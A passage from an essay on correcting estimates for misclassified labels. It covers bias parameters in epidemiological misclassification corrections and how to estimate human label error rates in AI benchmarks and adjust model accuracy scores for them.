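The margin over no correction is small, though. Setting one parameter 25% too low gave a strong-bias estimate of 1.58, compared with 1.46 without correction. That parameter is the odds ratio between the outcome and the true exposure among people with the same label and the same recorded confounder. Setting it wrongly accounts for nearly all of the loss of accuracy in the table.

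### A parameter that is almost the answer

The correct value of this parameter was 2.07 in the strong-bias dataset and 1.78 in the weak-bias one, and the odds ratio the analyst wants to estimate is 2.00. The parameter sets how much more often the correction fills in "exposed" for people who have the outcome, and the final regression then estimates the association this created.

If label errors do not depend on the outcome, the two quantities are the same. Compared with the whole population, the group with positive labels is missing a fixed fraction of the truly exposed and a different fixed fraction of the unexposed, whatever their outcomes. These fractions cancel in the odds ratio between true exposure and outcome, so the odds ratio is the same in this group as in the whole population. In the simulated data, label errors depended slightly on the outcome and the other biases also had an effect,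 which is why 2.07 and 1.78 are close to 2.00 but not equal to it.

The parameter for label quality mattered far less. In the strong-bias dataset its correct value was 4.93, and changing it to 6.16 or 3.69 moved the corrected odds ratio only to 2.02 or 2.04. A correction based on label sensitivity and specificity works very differently, because it estimates the association from the data and requires the analyst to specify only how accurate the labels are.

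Brendel and colleagues did not test a parameter that was wrong by a factor of two, but their results allow a rough extrapolation, which is not in their paper. In the strong-bias dataset, a 25% change in the outcome parameter moved the estimate by about 22%. If the relationship stays linear on the log scale, doubling the parameter would give an odds ratio of about 3.7, and halving it would give about 1.1. For the weak-bias dataset, the figures are about 3.3 and 1.2. All four are further from 2.00 than the uncorrected estimates. By the same extrapolation, the correction becomes worse than no correction once the outcome parameter is roughly 30% off, so the 25% error in the simulation was close to that threshold.

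The assumed association between exposure and disease matters less when the labels are good. Suppose an analyst corrected the solvent study in this way, using the right probabilities for the controls but assuming an odds ratio twice the true 2.43. The corrected odds ratio would be 2.97, and assuming half the true value would give 1.97. Doubling or halving the assumed value therefore changes the result by about a fifth, because most people's exposure is clear from the questionnaire alone. If the labels were worthless, the corrected odds ratio would equal the assumed one.

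Finding a value for this parameter is awkward. Brendel and colleagues suggest taking one from the literature, expert opinion or a subset of participants with better exposure data. If that subset also has outcome data, an analyst can estimate the association directly from it. Asking experts for the value means asking them for something very close to the study's result.

### Every parameter doubled

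Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases*, ran the method with doubled parameters. Their simulation is based on a real cohort of 5,279 infants in Melbourne, used to study whether breastfeeding in the first year lowers the risk of asthma at age six. Parents reported both the breastfeeding and the asthma, so either could be misclassified. The study did not record whether mothers had high blood pressure in pregnancy, which may affect both. The cohort included only families who consented and understood English, and many of them dropped out before the children turned six. Correcting for all these problems takes six regressions.

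The combined correction worked well when the assumed parameters were correct. Relative bias (the average error divided by the true value) was 4% for the logarithm of the risk ratio (the risk of asthma with breastfeeding divided by the risk without it). Coverage (the share of simulated datasets whose 95% interval contains the true value) was 0.92, and the ideal is 0.95. When all the assumed parameters were doubled, relative bias was −1,431% and coverage was 0.20.

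On the usual definition, a relative bias of −1,431% means that the average estimate had the wrong sign and was about 13 times as far from zero as the truth. The percentage is so large partly because the true effect must have been small. For example, if the true risk ratio was 0.95, the average estimate would correspond to a risk ratio of about 2. Even if the average estimate was as extreme as 10 or 0.1, the true ratio would lie between 0.84 and 1.19. The same error on the log scale would be a much smaller percentage of a strong effect.

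The doubling had a much milder average effect on the risk difference (one risk minus the other). The average bias stayed small, but coverage fell to 0.29, so about seven in ten intervals missed the true value.

Wijesuriya and colleagues also corrected for one bias at a time. Doubling the parameters barely changed the analysis that corrected only for the hidden confounder, but the analyses that corrected for misclassification broke down. This matches the table above, where errors in the parameters for the true exposure mattered far more than errors in those for the confounder or for participation.

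It is harder to say how large a mistake the doubling was. The preprint defines the bias parameters as regression coefficients and doubles them, which probably acted on log-odds and squared the odds ratios. If the intercepts were doubled too, every person's odds were squared. A child's 10% chance of having asthma would then become 1.2%, and an 80% chance would become 94%. This may explain why the average bias in the risk difference was small, since two risks close to zero can differ only slightly, even if their ratio is misleading.

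There is also a mistake in the preprint's table of parameters. The table lists misclassification odds ratios of 1.70 and 0.54 for the two parental reports. The label sensitivities and specificities stated in the same table imply about 47 and 44. The difference comes from the formula for false positives, which has the specificity where one minus the specificity belongs. For the label with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.84, whose correct misclassification odds ratio is 47.25, the mistaken formula gives

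[0.90 / 0.10] ÷ [0.84 / 0.16] = 1.71

A sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.90 likewise give a misclassification odds ratio of 43.9 when calculated correctly and 0.54 when calculated incorrectly. A report with an odds ratio of 1.70 is only weakly associated with the truth. With an odds ratio of 0.54, people with a positive report are less likely to be truly positive than people with a negative one.

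The simulation could have used either pair of odds ratios. It probably used the same pair to generate the data and to correct them, because otherwise the correction would have failed before the coefficients were doubled. If it used 1.70 and 0.54, the parents' reports carried almost no information, and doubling the coefficients changed the odds ratios to about 2.9 and 0.3. If it used 47 and 44, doubling changed them to about 2,200 and 1,900, so the correction treated the reports as almost perfect. Neither case resembles that of an analyst who believes a label misses 10% of true positives when it misses 20%.

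In the solvent study, the effect of doubling every coefficient, which squares everyone's odds of true exposure, depends heavily on the quality of the labels. With the questionnaire as it is, doubling lowers the corrected odds ratio only slightly, from 2.43 to about 2.2. If the questionnaire instead labels 84% of unexposed people as exposed, which is what the mistaken formula amounts to, doubling raises the odds ratio to about 5.9.

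The doubled runs support only the conclusion that a combined correction that works almost perfectly with the right parameters can give intervals that usually miss the true value when the parameters are badly wrong. The danger comes from errors in the misclassification parameters. The −1,431% figure does not estimate the effect of assumed error rates that are off by a factor of two.

*Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, targets only the risk ratio. Its abstract and introduction describe the simulations as comparing correction of biases one at a time with correcting them together, and do not mention doubled parameters. Anyone who cites the simulations with doubled parameters should cite the 2025 preprint and mention the problem with its table.

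### The smoking data, corrected in three ways

The smoking and lung cancer data of Corbin and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves and knew that the true odds ratio was 8.18, not 3.08. They relabelled 20% of smokers and 10% of never-smokers, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. These are slightly below the lowest values, 0.82 and 0.91, in nine studies that had checked people's reports of smoking against cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine.

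They then corrected the relabelled data with three methods. The first, sensitivity-specificity imputation, is the correction from the solvent example. The second, direct imputation, has the same structure as the exposure step in the simulations above. The analyst assumes how likely a person with a given label is to be a true smoker, which requires the error rates and assumed values for the odds ratio between smoking and lung cancer and the share of smokers in the population. The third, a fully Bayesian analysis, gives every unknown quantity a probability distribution and uses the data to update all of them together.

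With the right error rates, sensitivity-specificity imputation gave an odds ratio of 8.00. Halving the false-negative rate to 0.10 lowered the estimate to 4.38, about half the true value, and the 95% interval (3.07 to 6.26) excluded the true value. Doubling the false-positive rate to 0.20 raised the estimate only to 9.54, with an interval from 4.75 to 19.16. Doubling the false-negative rate to 0.40 gives an impossible value, because it implies a label sensitivity of 0.60 and the data require one above 0.76.

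For direct imputation, Corbin and colleagues varied both the error rates and the assumed odds ratio between smoking and lung cancer. For women, they tried the odds ratio in the original data, 6.93, as well as about half and about twice that value. They kept the ratio between the odds ratios for men and women constant.

| Assumed false-negative and false-positive rates | Assumed odds ratio 3.5 | Assumed odds ratio 6.93 (true) | Assumed odds ratio 14 |
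|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 (too high) | 5.40 | 9.56 | 17.72 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 (true) | 4.86 | 7.60 | 12.89 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 (too low) | 3.88 | 5.06 | 7.40 |

Even when the assumed error rates are right, as in the middle row, the result ranges from 4.86 to 12.89 depending on the analyst's prior belief about smoking and lung cancer. The 95% intervals excluded 8.18 in six of the nine cells. The second-best estimate in the table, 7.40, comes from combining an odds ratio that was twice too high with labels assumed to be much more accurate than they were. These two errors happen to cancel, and an analyst without the original data could not tell.

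Direct imputation needs no limits on the assumed values, because no combination of them can produce a negative number of smokers. Corbin and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also removes a warning of wrong assumptions. If the analyst assumes a sensitivity of 0.60 for these data, sensitivity-specificity imputation fails visibly, whereas direct imputation returns a normal-looking odds ratio.

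Everything so far treats the assumed error rates as exact, but analysts usually have only partial knowledge of them. Gustafson, Le and Saskin (2001) addressed this situation in *Case-control analysis with partial knowledge of exposure misclassification probabilities*. Saskin warned in a thesis on the same problem that small mistakes in the assumed rates can do damage, but also found that a Bayesian analysis reduces the damage because it includes the uncertainty about the rates.

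The smoking data support this to some degree. The results below are for error-rate distributions that were centred correctly.

| Method, with uncertain error rates | What the analyst assumed about smoking and lung cancer | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-specificity imputation | Nothing | 8.18 | 2.99–23.17 |
| Direct imputation | Centred on the true value | 7.45 | 3.06–26.07 |
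| Bayesian analysis | Almost nothing | 11.63 | 4.44–48.51 |
| Bayesian analysis | Centred on the true value | 8.03 | 4.23–21.78 |

The Bayesian analysis that assumed almost nothing about the association overestimated the odds ratio by 42%, even though its assumed error rates were centred on the correct values. This is probably because label sensitivities just above 0.76 fit the data but imply very large odds ratios, and the analysis did not treat such odds ratios as unlikely. The version that came close to 8.18 used a distribution centred on the odds ratio from the original data, a value that a real analyst would not have.

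The Bayesian method is most useful when the assumed association is wrong. With an assumed odds ratio of 3.5, direct imputation with uncertain parameters gave 4.83 and the Bayesian analysis gave 6.70. With an assumed odds ratio of 14, they gave 12.59 and 10.63. The data therefore corrected part of the error in the assumed odds ratio. The Bayesian method is less useful when the assumed error rates are wrong, since its results changed more than those of direct imputation when the assumed label accuracy changed.

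Two intervals in Corbin and colleagues' table narrowly exclude 8.18, although they state that the intervals allowing for uncertain error rates always included it. Both occurred when the distributions were centred on a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Sensitivity-specificity imputation gave 4.12 (interval 2.64 to 8.09), and the Bayesian analysis centred on the true association gave 4.47 (interval 3.14 to 8.12). The specificity distribution had 95% of its weight between 0.97 and 1.00, so it practically excluded the true value of 0.90 from the start.

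One dataset cannot show how often such intervals would contain the truth over many studies. The relabelling also matched the 20% and 10% rates exactly, without the chance variation of real errors. Corbin and colleagues caution that the intervals from the fixed and probabilistic corrections are not valid confidence intervals and can have poor coverage when the true error rates are far from the assumed ones.

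## Estimating how often human labels are wrong

Anyone who scores an AI system against human labels has to estimate the labels' error rates, usually on a small budget, whereas Corbin and colleagues did not have to do this for their relabelled smoking data. Evaluators can ask better judges to recheck a random sample, count how often annotators disagree, recheck only the items on which the model and the label differ, or use a rate from another dataset. Any of these methods can give an estimate that is off by a factor of two, and some tend to be off in a particular direction.

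### Rechecking a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the label error rate, e, is to have someone more reliable than the original annotators relabel a random sample of items, then calculate the share of original labels that were wrong. If the checkers find 5 errors in 100 items, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice the 5% estimate.

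| Items rechecked | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for e |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |

With 400 items, the interval excludes both 2.5% and 10%, but the estimate could still be off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The relative width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of errors found, so cleaner datasets need larger checks. At a true rate of 1%, finding 20 errors takes about 2,000 items. A sample of 100 would contain no errors 37% of the time, and finding none in 100 items is still compatible with a rate as high as 3.6%.

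These intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. An evaluator who keeps checking labels until the interval is narrow enough needs a method that allows for repeated looks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator consults them. It tests them on 30,908 records from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 8.09% of the labels wrong. Two versions of the method needed a median of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to reach a margin of two percentage points, while a sample size fixed in advance would have needed roughly 700.

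People who recheck labels also make mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one annotator recheck 200 images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a strong classifier had repeatedly failed to recognise. The annotator could decide 143 of them and judged 41% of those labels wrong. On control images with known answers, the same annotator caught 10 of 14 wrong labels and never rejected a correct one. Dividing 41% by 10/14 gives a corrected error rate of 57%. This is the correction from the solvent study, with a false-positive rate of zero. The interval widens from 33–48% to 40–90% because the annotator's miss rate was estimated from only 14 images.

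Whether checkers can see the existing label also matters. The auditor for *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, worked with the automatic labels hidden. The reviewers of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded AI agent runs, saw each run's labels and changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts in the whole benchmark, four of them from unsafe to safe. The labels may well be that accurate, but reviewers who see an existing label probably disagree with it less often than reviewers who label from scratch.

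### Separate rates for positive and negative items

A single e is not enough for the correction, which needs the label sensitivity Se and the false-positive rate f. If p is the true share of positive items, the three are related by

e = p·(1 − Se) + (1 − p)·f

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts in a safety dataset are truly harmful and 50 labels are wrong, so e is 5%. If all 50 errors are harmful prompts labeled "safe", Se is 0.50 and the labels give half the true number of harmful prompts. If all 50 are harmless prompts labeled "harmful", Se is 1, f is 5.6%, and the labels give 50% too many. A random sample of 400 prompts would include only about 40 harmful ones, so the estimate of Se would be much less precise than that of e.

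Evaluators often get around this by sampling equal numbers of items with positive and negative labels. This gives predictive values, not error rates, and confusing the two can reverse the conclusion. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar V, 2026) describes a dataset for detecting whether a speaker in a Tamil phone call has finished talking. A simple rule, not a person, labelled the pauses in the calls, but the arithmetic is the same. A listener who could not see the labels judged 197 clips and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels, 44.4% of the "unfinished" labels, and 70.1% overall.

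If the listener's agreement rates hold throughout the full pool, the rule misses most finished speech but rarely labels unfinished speech as finished, the opposite of how it first appears. The rule labelled 4,751 pauses in the pool as finished and 11,462 as unfinished. At those agreement rates, about 10,900 pauses were truly finished, and the rule found only about 4,560 of them. The label sensitivity is then about 0.42 and the false-positive rate only about 4%. The negative labels are poor because they include the many finished pauses that the rule missed. The overall figure of 70.1% applies only to a sample with equal numbers of both labels, and in the pool it would be about 59%.

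### Disagreement between annotators

Many datasets come with two or more labels per item, so evaluators can measure disagreement at no extra cost. It is not the same as error. If two annotators each get 5% of yes-or-no items wrong, independently of each other, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of items. Reading that as the label error rate nearly doubles it. If d is the rate of disagreement, the error rate of each annotator under the same assumptions is

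e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The more people rate each item, the further the rate of split votes rises above each rater's own error rate. In *MIRROR*, five people rated 600 items and split on 14.5% of them. Five raters who each err independently 3% of the time would split on about 14%, so the raters may have been quite careful. In a separate audit of 420 items, one of the researchers found a single genuine error in the benchmark's automatic labels.

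Shared misunderstandings have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Suppose that a labelling guide is unclear about requests for poison recipes in fiction, and both annotators misread it in the same way on 4% of items. Each also mislabels another 1% that the other labels correctly. Both have an error rate of 5%, but they disagree on only 2% of items, so the formula gives an error rate of 1%.

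Disagreement does give a lower limit on error rates. When a yes-or-no question has a true answer, exactly one of two disagreeing annotators is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and Guo compared their verdicts on whether each original label was right. The verdicts differ for 14% of images, so the teams' average error rate is at least 7%. One team put the error rate of the original labels at 11.1%, the other at 15.7%. Even careful relabelling can therefore have an error rate not much smaller than the one it is meant to measure.

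### Rechecking only the disputed items

When checking is expensive, evaluators often look only at items where the model's answer differs from the label. This misses every shared error, where the label is wrong and the model agrees with it. If the true label error rate is e and shared errors make up a fraction x of all items, the recheck can find errors in at most a fraction e − x of items.

Rechecking only the labels that a classifier disagrees with can miss many errors. In Guo's tests, a typical ImageNet classifier disagreed with the label on about 53% of the wrongly labelled images and gave the same wrong answer on the rest. Rechecking only its disagreements would put the error rate at about 6% instead of 11%. Many of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet labels, so they probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

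Requiring more models to disagree with a label before rechecking it raises the share of rechecks that find an error, but misses more of the errors. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. By Guo's counts, those wrong labels are only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. The 61% is useful for cleaning the data but badly misleading as an estimate of e.

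*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flags a cybersecurity benchmark question when at least half of the models choose the same answer and that answer contradicts the key. An AI verifier with access to authoritative sources checked 998 flagged questions and confirmed 23.8% as mislabelled. The paper declines to extrapolate this rate to whole benchmarks. A figure from a preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance is easier to mistake for the error rate of a whole test. As EconoTimes reported in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions. The 63 errors are 1.2% of the 5,406 questions, which is a lower limit for the test's error rate because nobody counted the wrong keys that the models agreed with.

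Safety datasets often have the same problem. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that were hard for a classifier to judge. The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Those shares describe hard prompts only, and the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on an AI safety classifier, three auditors reviewed labels only where the classifier had flagged a violation. They unanimously reversed 14.67% in the dataset BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. This kind of check can find harmful content labeled safe but not safe content labeled harmful, so it provides no information about f.

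Some datasets have shared errors built in. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine safety datasets and relabelled them with three language models. It kept the models' label for the 20,133 items on which all three agreed. People reviewed only the other 12,327, so any mistake that all three models made remains in the final labels.

The remedy is to also check some of the items on which the model and the label agree. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 items, and rechecking all 1,000 finds 300 wrong labels. Those errors alone put the label error rate e at 3%. If the checkers also draw 200 of the 9,000 agreed items and find 4 wrong labels, they can estimate that the model and the label share 180 errors, which raises e to 4.8%. The interval for 4 in 200 runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so e could be anything from about 3.5% to 7.5%. All of this uncertainty comes from the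 agreed items, because every disagreement was rechecked.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used an AI auditor to review the answer keys of 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. Sixty questions are too few to show that errors are rare in the last group, because even if none of them had an error, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would extend to about 6%. The AI auditor is also likely to share some mistakes with the models.

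The error in an audit's estimate also depends on how the human checks are divided among groups of items. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of one model's answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when checks were proportional to group size. A plain random sample would give about 2.8, so proportional division helped a little and equal division made the estimate much worse. Checking only hard items is worse still. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's precision, the share of its positive calls that were right, was 0.667 on 81 hard items and 0.958 (23 of 24) in a representative audit.

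### Borrowing a rate, and what recent audits found

An evaluator with no budget for checking labels can use an error rate from a published audit. A common choice is a 2021 estimate, cited in *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. Recent audits suggest that such an average is a poor guide to any one dataset.

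Audits of the same benchmark can report error rates that differ by more than a factor of seven. BIRD tests whether a system can turn a question into a correct database query. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random BIRD items by hand and found 68 wrong reference answers, or 34%. It lists other audits of BIRD with rates from 6.9% to over 50%, and attributes the spread to different methods and definitions of an error. Its automatic detector, corrected for its own error rates, gives an estimate of 37%, with an interval of 30% to 43%. A revision of the benchmark by five PhD students and a group of engineers left 47 of the 68 errors in place.

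FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much a first check can miss. According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers (5.7%) and six problems with missing assumptions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

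Error rates for safety data are mostly lower, though the audits are harder to compare. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and responses, reports that people judged 94.3% of 4,500 checked instances correct. This check was done during construction to find systematic errors before the final version, so 5.7% may not be the error rate of the released labels.

| Dataset | Source | What people or models checked | Result |
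|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, validation images | Guo | All images, relabelled by two teams | 11.1% or 15.7% wrong |
| CIFAR-10, test images | Guo | All images, about 50 human votes each | 0.8% wrong |
| ImageNet-A | Guo | 200 sampled images, one annotator, 140 decided | 10% wrong (5–16%) |
| BIRD | Zhou and colleagues | 200 random items, by hand | 34% wrong |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All problems, AI-assisted, then human review | 42% with errors |
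| SafeAtlas-VL | *SafeAtlas-VL* | 4,500 instances, by people | 5.7% not correct |
| ATBench | *ATBench* | All runs, two reviewers and a third for disputes | 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts changed |
| WildGuardMix | Ferrao and colleagues | 1,275 hard prompts, by people | 27.5% changed, hard prompts only |

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are both photo collections with one label per image, but their error rates differ by a factor of fourteen. Borrowing an error rate from an audited dataset is easiest to defend when the labels themselves came from that dataset. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace errors that later benchmarks copied unchanged from their sources. But the rate changes if the later benchmark kept only some of the items. Half of ImageNet-Hard consists of ImageNet images that a classifier got wrong. Among those images with a clear verdict, Guo found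 that the key had no correct answer for 32%, about three times the rate in ImageNet as a whole.

### Items with no single true answer

All these methods assume that every item has a right answer. In the medical study, the auditor's first pass flagged 68 of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, and a second look confirmed 60 of the flags. Four of those answer keys were wrong, two were outdated, and 15 had an equally defensible alternative. The other 39 questions were ambiguous. The error rate among the 445 questions is 1.3% if only wrong and outdated keys count, and 13.5% if all 60 do. Because a single rate would hide this tenfold difference, evaluators can report two shares, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) does when it counts definitely wrong labels separately from doubtful ones.

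Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that for many such tasks, a system should be judged by its agreement with people, not with a hidden truth. If no objective answer exists, or if mistakes on obvious and borderline items do unequal harm, they recommend scoring the system against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

The usual alternative, scoring against a majority vote, distorts the result. Suppose 60% of raters would call each comment in a set abusive, and a classifier calls all of them abusive. It agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. Against the majority of three raters it scores about 65%, and its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, although raters disagree as much as before.

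Resnick and colleagues define rater equivalence to make such scores easier to interpret. They simulate human panels of increasing size, combine each panel's labels into one prediction per item, and score those predictions against other raters' labels, as they do the classifier's. Rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that beats the classifier. In their illustration it is 1.96, so the classifier does better than one rater and slightly worse than two. The calculation needs no label error rate, but the result depends on who the raters are, and a poor method of combining the panel's labels makes the classifier look better than it is.

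A panel's judgment is a poor target when its raters share a misunderstanding, because the system then gets credit for repeating it. When a written policy settles each case, a split vote on a comment reflects errors, and correcting for them makes sense. Without such a policy, the correction removes real differences of opinion as if they were mistakes. Resnick and colleagues accept that content moderation can be seen either way.

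They find no justified method for tasks that have an objective answer nobody can observe and where mistakes are equally harmful on easy and hard items. On such tasks, a larger panel can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly. They consider such tasks uncommon, but these tasks may be more common in AI safety evaluation. For example, whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work has an objective answer, but evaluators won't test the instructions to find out.

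## Correcting one AI score and repeating the correction

To correct a model's score, an evaluator needs estimates of both the label error rate, e, and the share of items on which the model repeats the label's mistake. The correction itself takes one line of algebra, but few evaluators have a figure for the second quantity.

### How wrong labels change an accuracy score

Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a message is spam. The observed accuracy is the share of items on which the model agrees with the label. Where the label is right, a model that agrees with it is right. Where the label is wrong, a model that agrees with it is wrong, and a model that disagrees must be right, because only one other answer exists. The observed score therefore gives undeserved credit for the shared errors, x, and withholds deserved credit on the other wrong labels, e − x. Undoing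 both gives

true accuracy = observed accuracy − x + (e − x) = observed accuracy + e − 2x

This holds for any model and any labels, as long as every item has a right answer. The simplest way to use it without knowing x is to assume independent errors. A model with true accuracy a is wrong on a share 1 − a of all items. Under independence it is wrong on the same share of the mislabelled ones, so x = e·(1 − a). Putting this into the equation and solving for a gives

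true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from the solvent study in another form. A right answer agrees with the label with probability 1 − e and a wrong answer with probability e, so 1 − e replaces Se and e replaces f. The formula also assumes that either the label or the model errs equally often on positive and negative items. When neither does, the result is slightly off, by less than a tenth of a point in the rare-class example below.

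### Halving and doubling the label error rate

Suppose a model agrees with the labels on 1,800 of 2,000 items (90%), and the evaluator assumes that 5% of the labels are wrong. The corrected score is then 0.85/0.90, or 94.4%. Rounded to whole items, the formula implies the following counts.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,794 | 94 | 1,888 |
| Model wrong | 106 | 6 | 112 |
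| Total | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

Almost half of the 200 disagreements are the labels' fault. The factor-of-two check gives the following scores.

| Assumed label error rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 90.0% |
| 2.5% (halved) | 92.1% |
| 5% | 94.4% |
| 10% (doubled) | 100% |

The corrected scores run from 92.1% to 100%, a span of almost eight points. The 95% sampling interval on the observed score is 90% ± 1.3 points, a span of 2.6 points. An evaluator who reports only the sampling interval therefore leaves out the larger uncertainty, which a bigger test set would not reduce.

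A score of 100% is a warning sign, because it means that the model never made a mistake and all 200 disagreements are label errors. Under independence, e cannot exceed 10% with these data, so the doubled rate is the highest possible value.

When e is near 5%, each additional percentage point of e raises the corrected score by about one point. If the 5% came from rechecking 400 labels and finding 20 errors, the interval for e is 3.1% to 7.6%, which gives corrected scores from 92.6% to 97.2%.

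If those 400 labels belong to the model's own test items, the evaluator can do better by scoring the model directly on the rechecked items. That score has a margin of about ±2.2 points. The correction has a margin of about ±2.6 points once the sampling error in e is included, and the correction still depends on independence. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods, bases the score on the rechecked items and uses the other 1,600 to reduce the noise, which would bring the margin down to about ±1.8 points. The formula is most useful when the evaluator has an error rate, for example from a published audit, but no corrected labels.

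### When the model repeats the labels' mistakes

Without the assumption of independence, x can be anything from zero to e. In the running example, the true accuracy can then be anywhere from 85% to 95% if e is 5%, from 87.5% to 92.5% if e is halved, and from 80% to 100% if e is doubled. The estimate under independence, 94.4%, is near the top of the range for an e of 5% because independence implies that the model repeats only 6 of the 100 wrong labels. If the model repeats more than half of them, its true accuracy is below the observed 90%, and the correction moves the score in the wrong direction.

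A model could plausibly share half of the label errors, since Guo's ImageNet classifiers repeated about 47% of the wrong labels. A yes-or-no model that did the same would have a true accuracy of 90.3%, so a 5% label error rate would barely change its score.

Models also share mistakes with each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models graded the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Some of the 51 items may have wrong reference labels, which are common among items that every model misses. But in half of the mistakes on these items, the model answered "contradiction", which looks more like a bias the judges share.

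The evaluator can measure x instead of assuming it. In the earlier audit example of 10,000 items, the model and the labels also agreed on 90%, and the audit estimated e − x at 3% and x at 1.8%. The corrected score is therefore 90 + 3 − 1.8, or 91.2%. The independence formula with the same e of 4.8% would have given 94.2%. Given the sampling error in x, the true score could be between about 88.5% and 92.5%, which excludes 94.2%.

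### More than two possible answers

With three or more answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong label may still be wrong, because it can pick another wrong answer. If w is the share of items where this happens, the exact equation becomes

true accuracy = observed accuracy + e − 2x − w

If the label and the model err independently and each spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, then for k possible answers

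true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e/(k − 1)) / (1 − k·e/(k − 1))

For the running example with four answers, this gives 94.6%, or 92.2% if e is halved and 100% if it is doubled. As the number of answers grows, the formula approaches observed accuracy divided by 1 − e, or 94.7%, so the number of answers hardly affects the result. If independence is not assumed, the range is still 85% to 95%.

It matters more to the recheck. A wrong label on a disputed item no longer means that the model is right, so the checker has to judge the model's answer too. Mistakes are also unlikely to be evenly spread on multiple-choice tests, because test writers make some wrong answers tempting. A tempting answer can mislead both the person who wrote the key and the model, which raises x.

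To estimate the share of items in each category instead of an accuracy, evaluators need a table of how often the labeller gives each label to items of each true category. This table has two unknown error rates for two categories and thirty for six. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated 1,000 papers with six review scores and a judge that avoided extreme scores. They estimated the table from 200 papers with known scores. The correction reduced the "weak accept" count from 312 to 265, close to the true 250. For "weak reject", where the true count was 300, the raw count was 22 too high and the corrected count was 20 too low. The standard errors for these two middle categories rose from about 3 papers to 12. Only about ten of the 200 papers would be true "strong rejects", too few to estimate five error rates well. Lee and colleagues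 suggest merging rare categories or assuming that the judge only confuses neighbouring scores.

### A rare class: harmful outputs

When one class is rare, accuracy can be high even if many of the labels for that class are wrong. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. Label sensitivity is 0.90 and label specificity is 0.98, so 97.6% of the labels are right. The model under test flags 90% of harmful outputs (a recall of 0.90) and has a model specificity of 0.95. Assume that its errors are independent of the label errors. The outputs labelled harmful consist of 450 that are harmful and 190 that are not.

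| Outputs labelled harmful | Number | Number the model flags |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 450 | 405 |
| Truly harmless | 190 | 9.5 |
| All | 640 | 414.5 |

The model's apparent recall is 414.5 out of 640, or 65%, instead of 90%. Its accuracy falls only from 94.8% to 92.6%. The label's false-positive rate is just 2%, but it applies to 9,500 harmless outputs, so 190 of them are wrongly labeled harmful. Each of these that the model correctly leaves unflagged counts as a miss.

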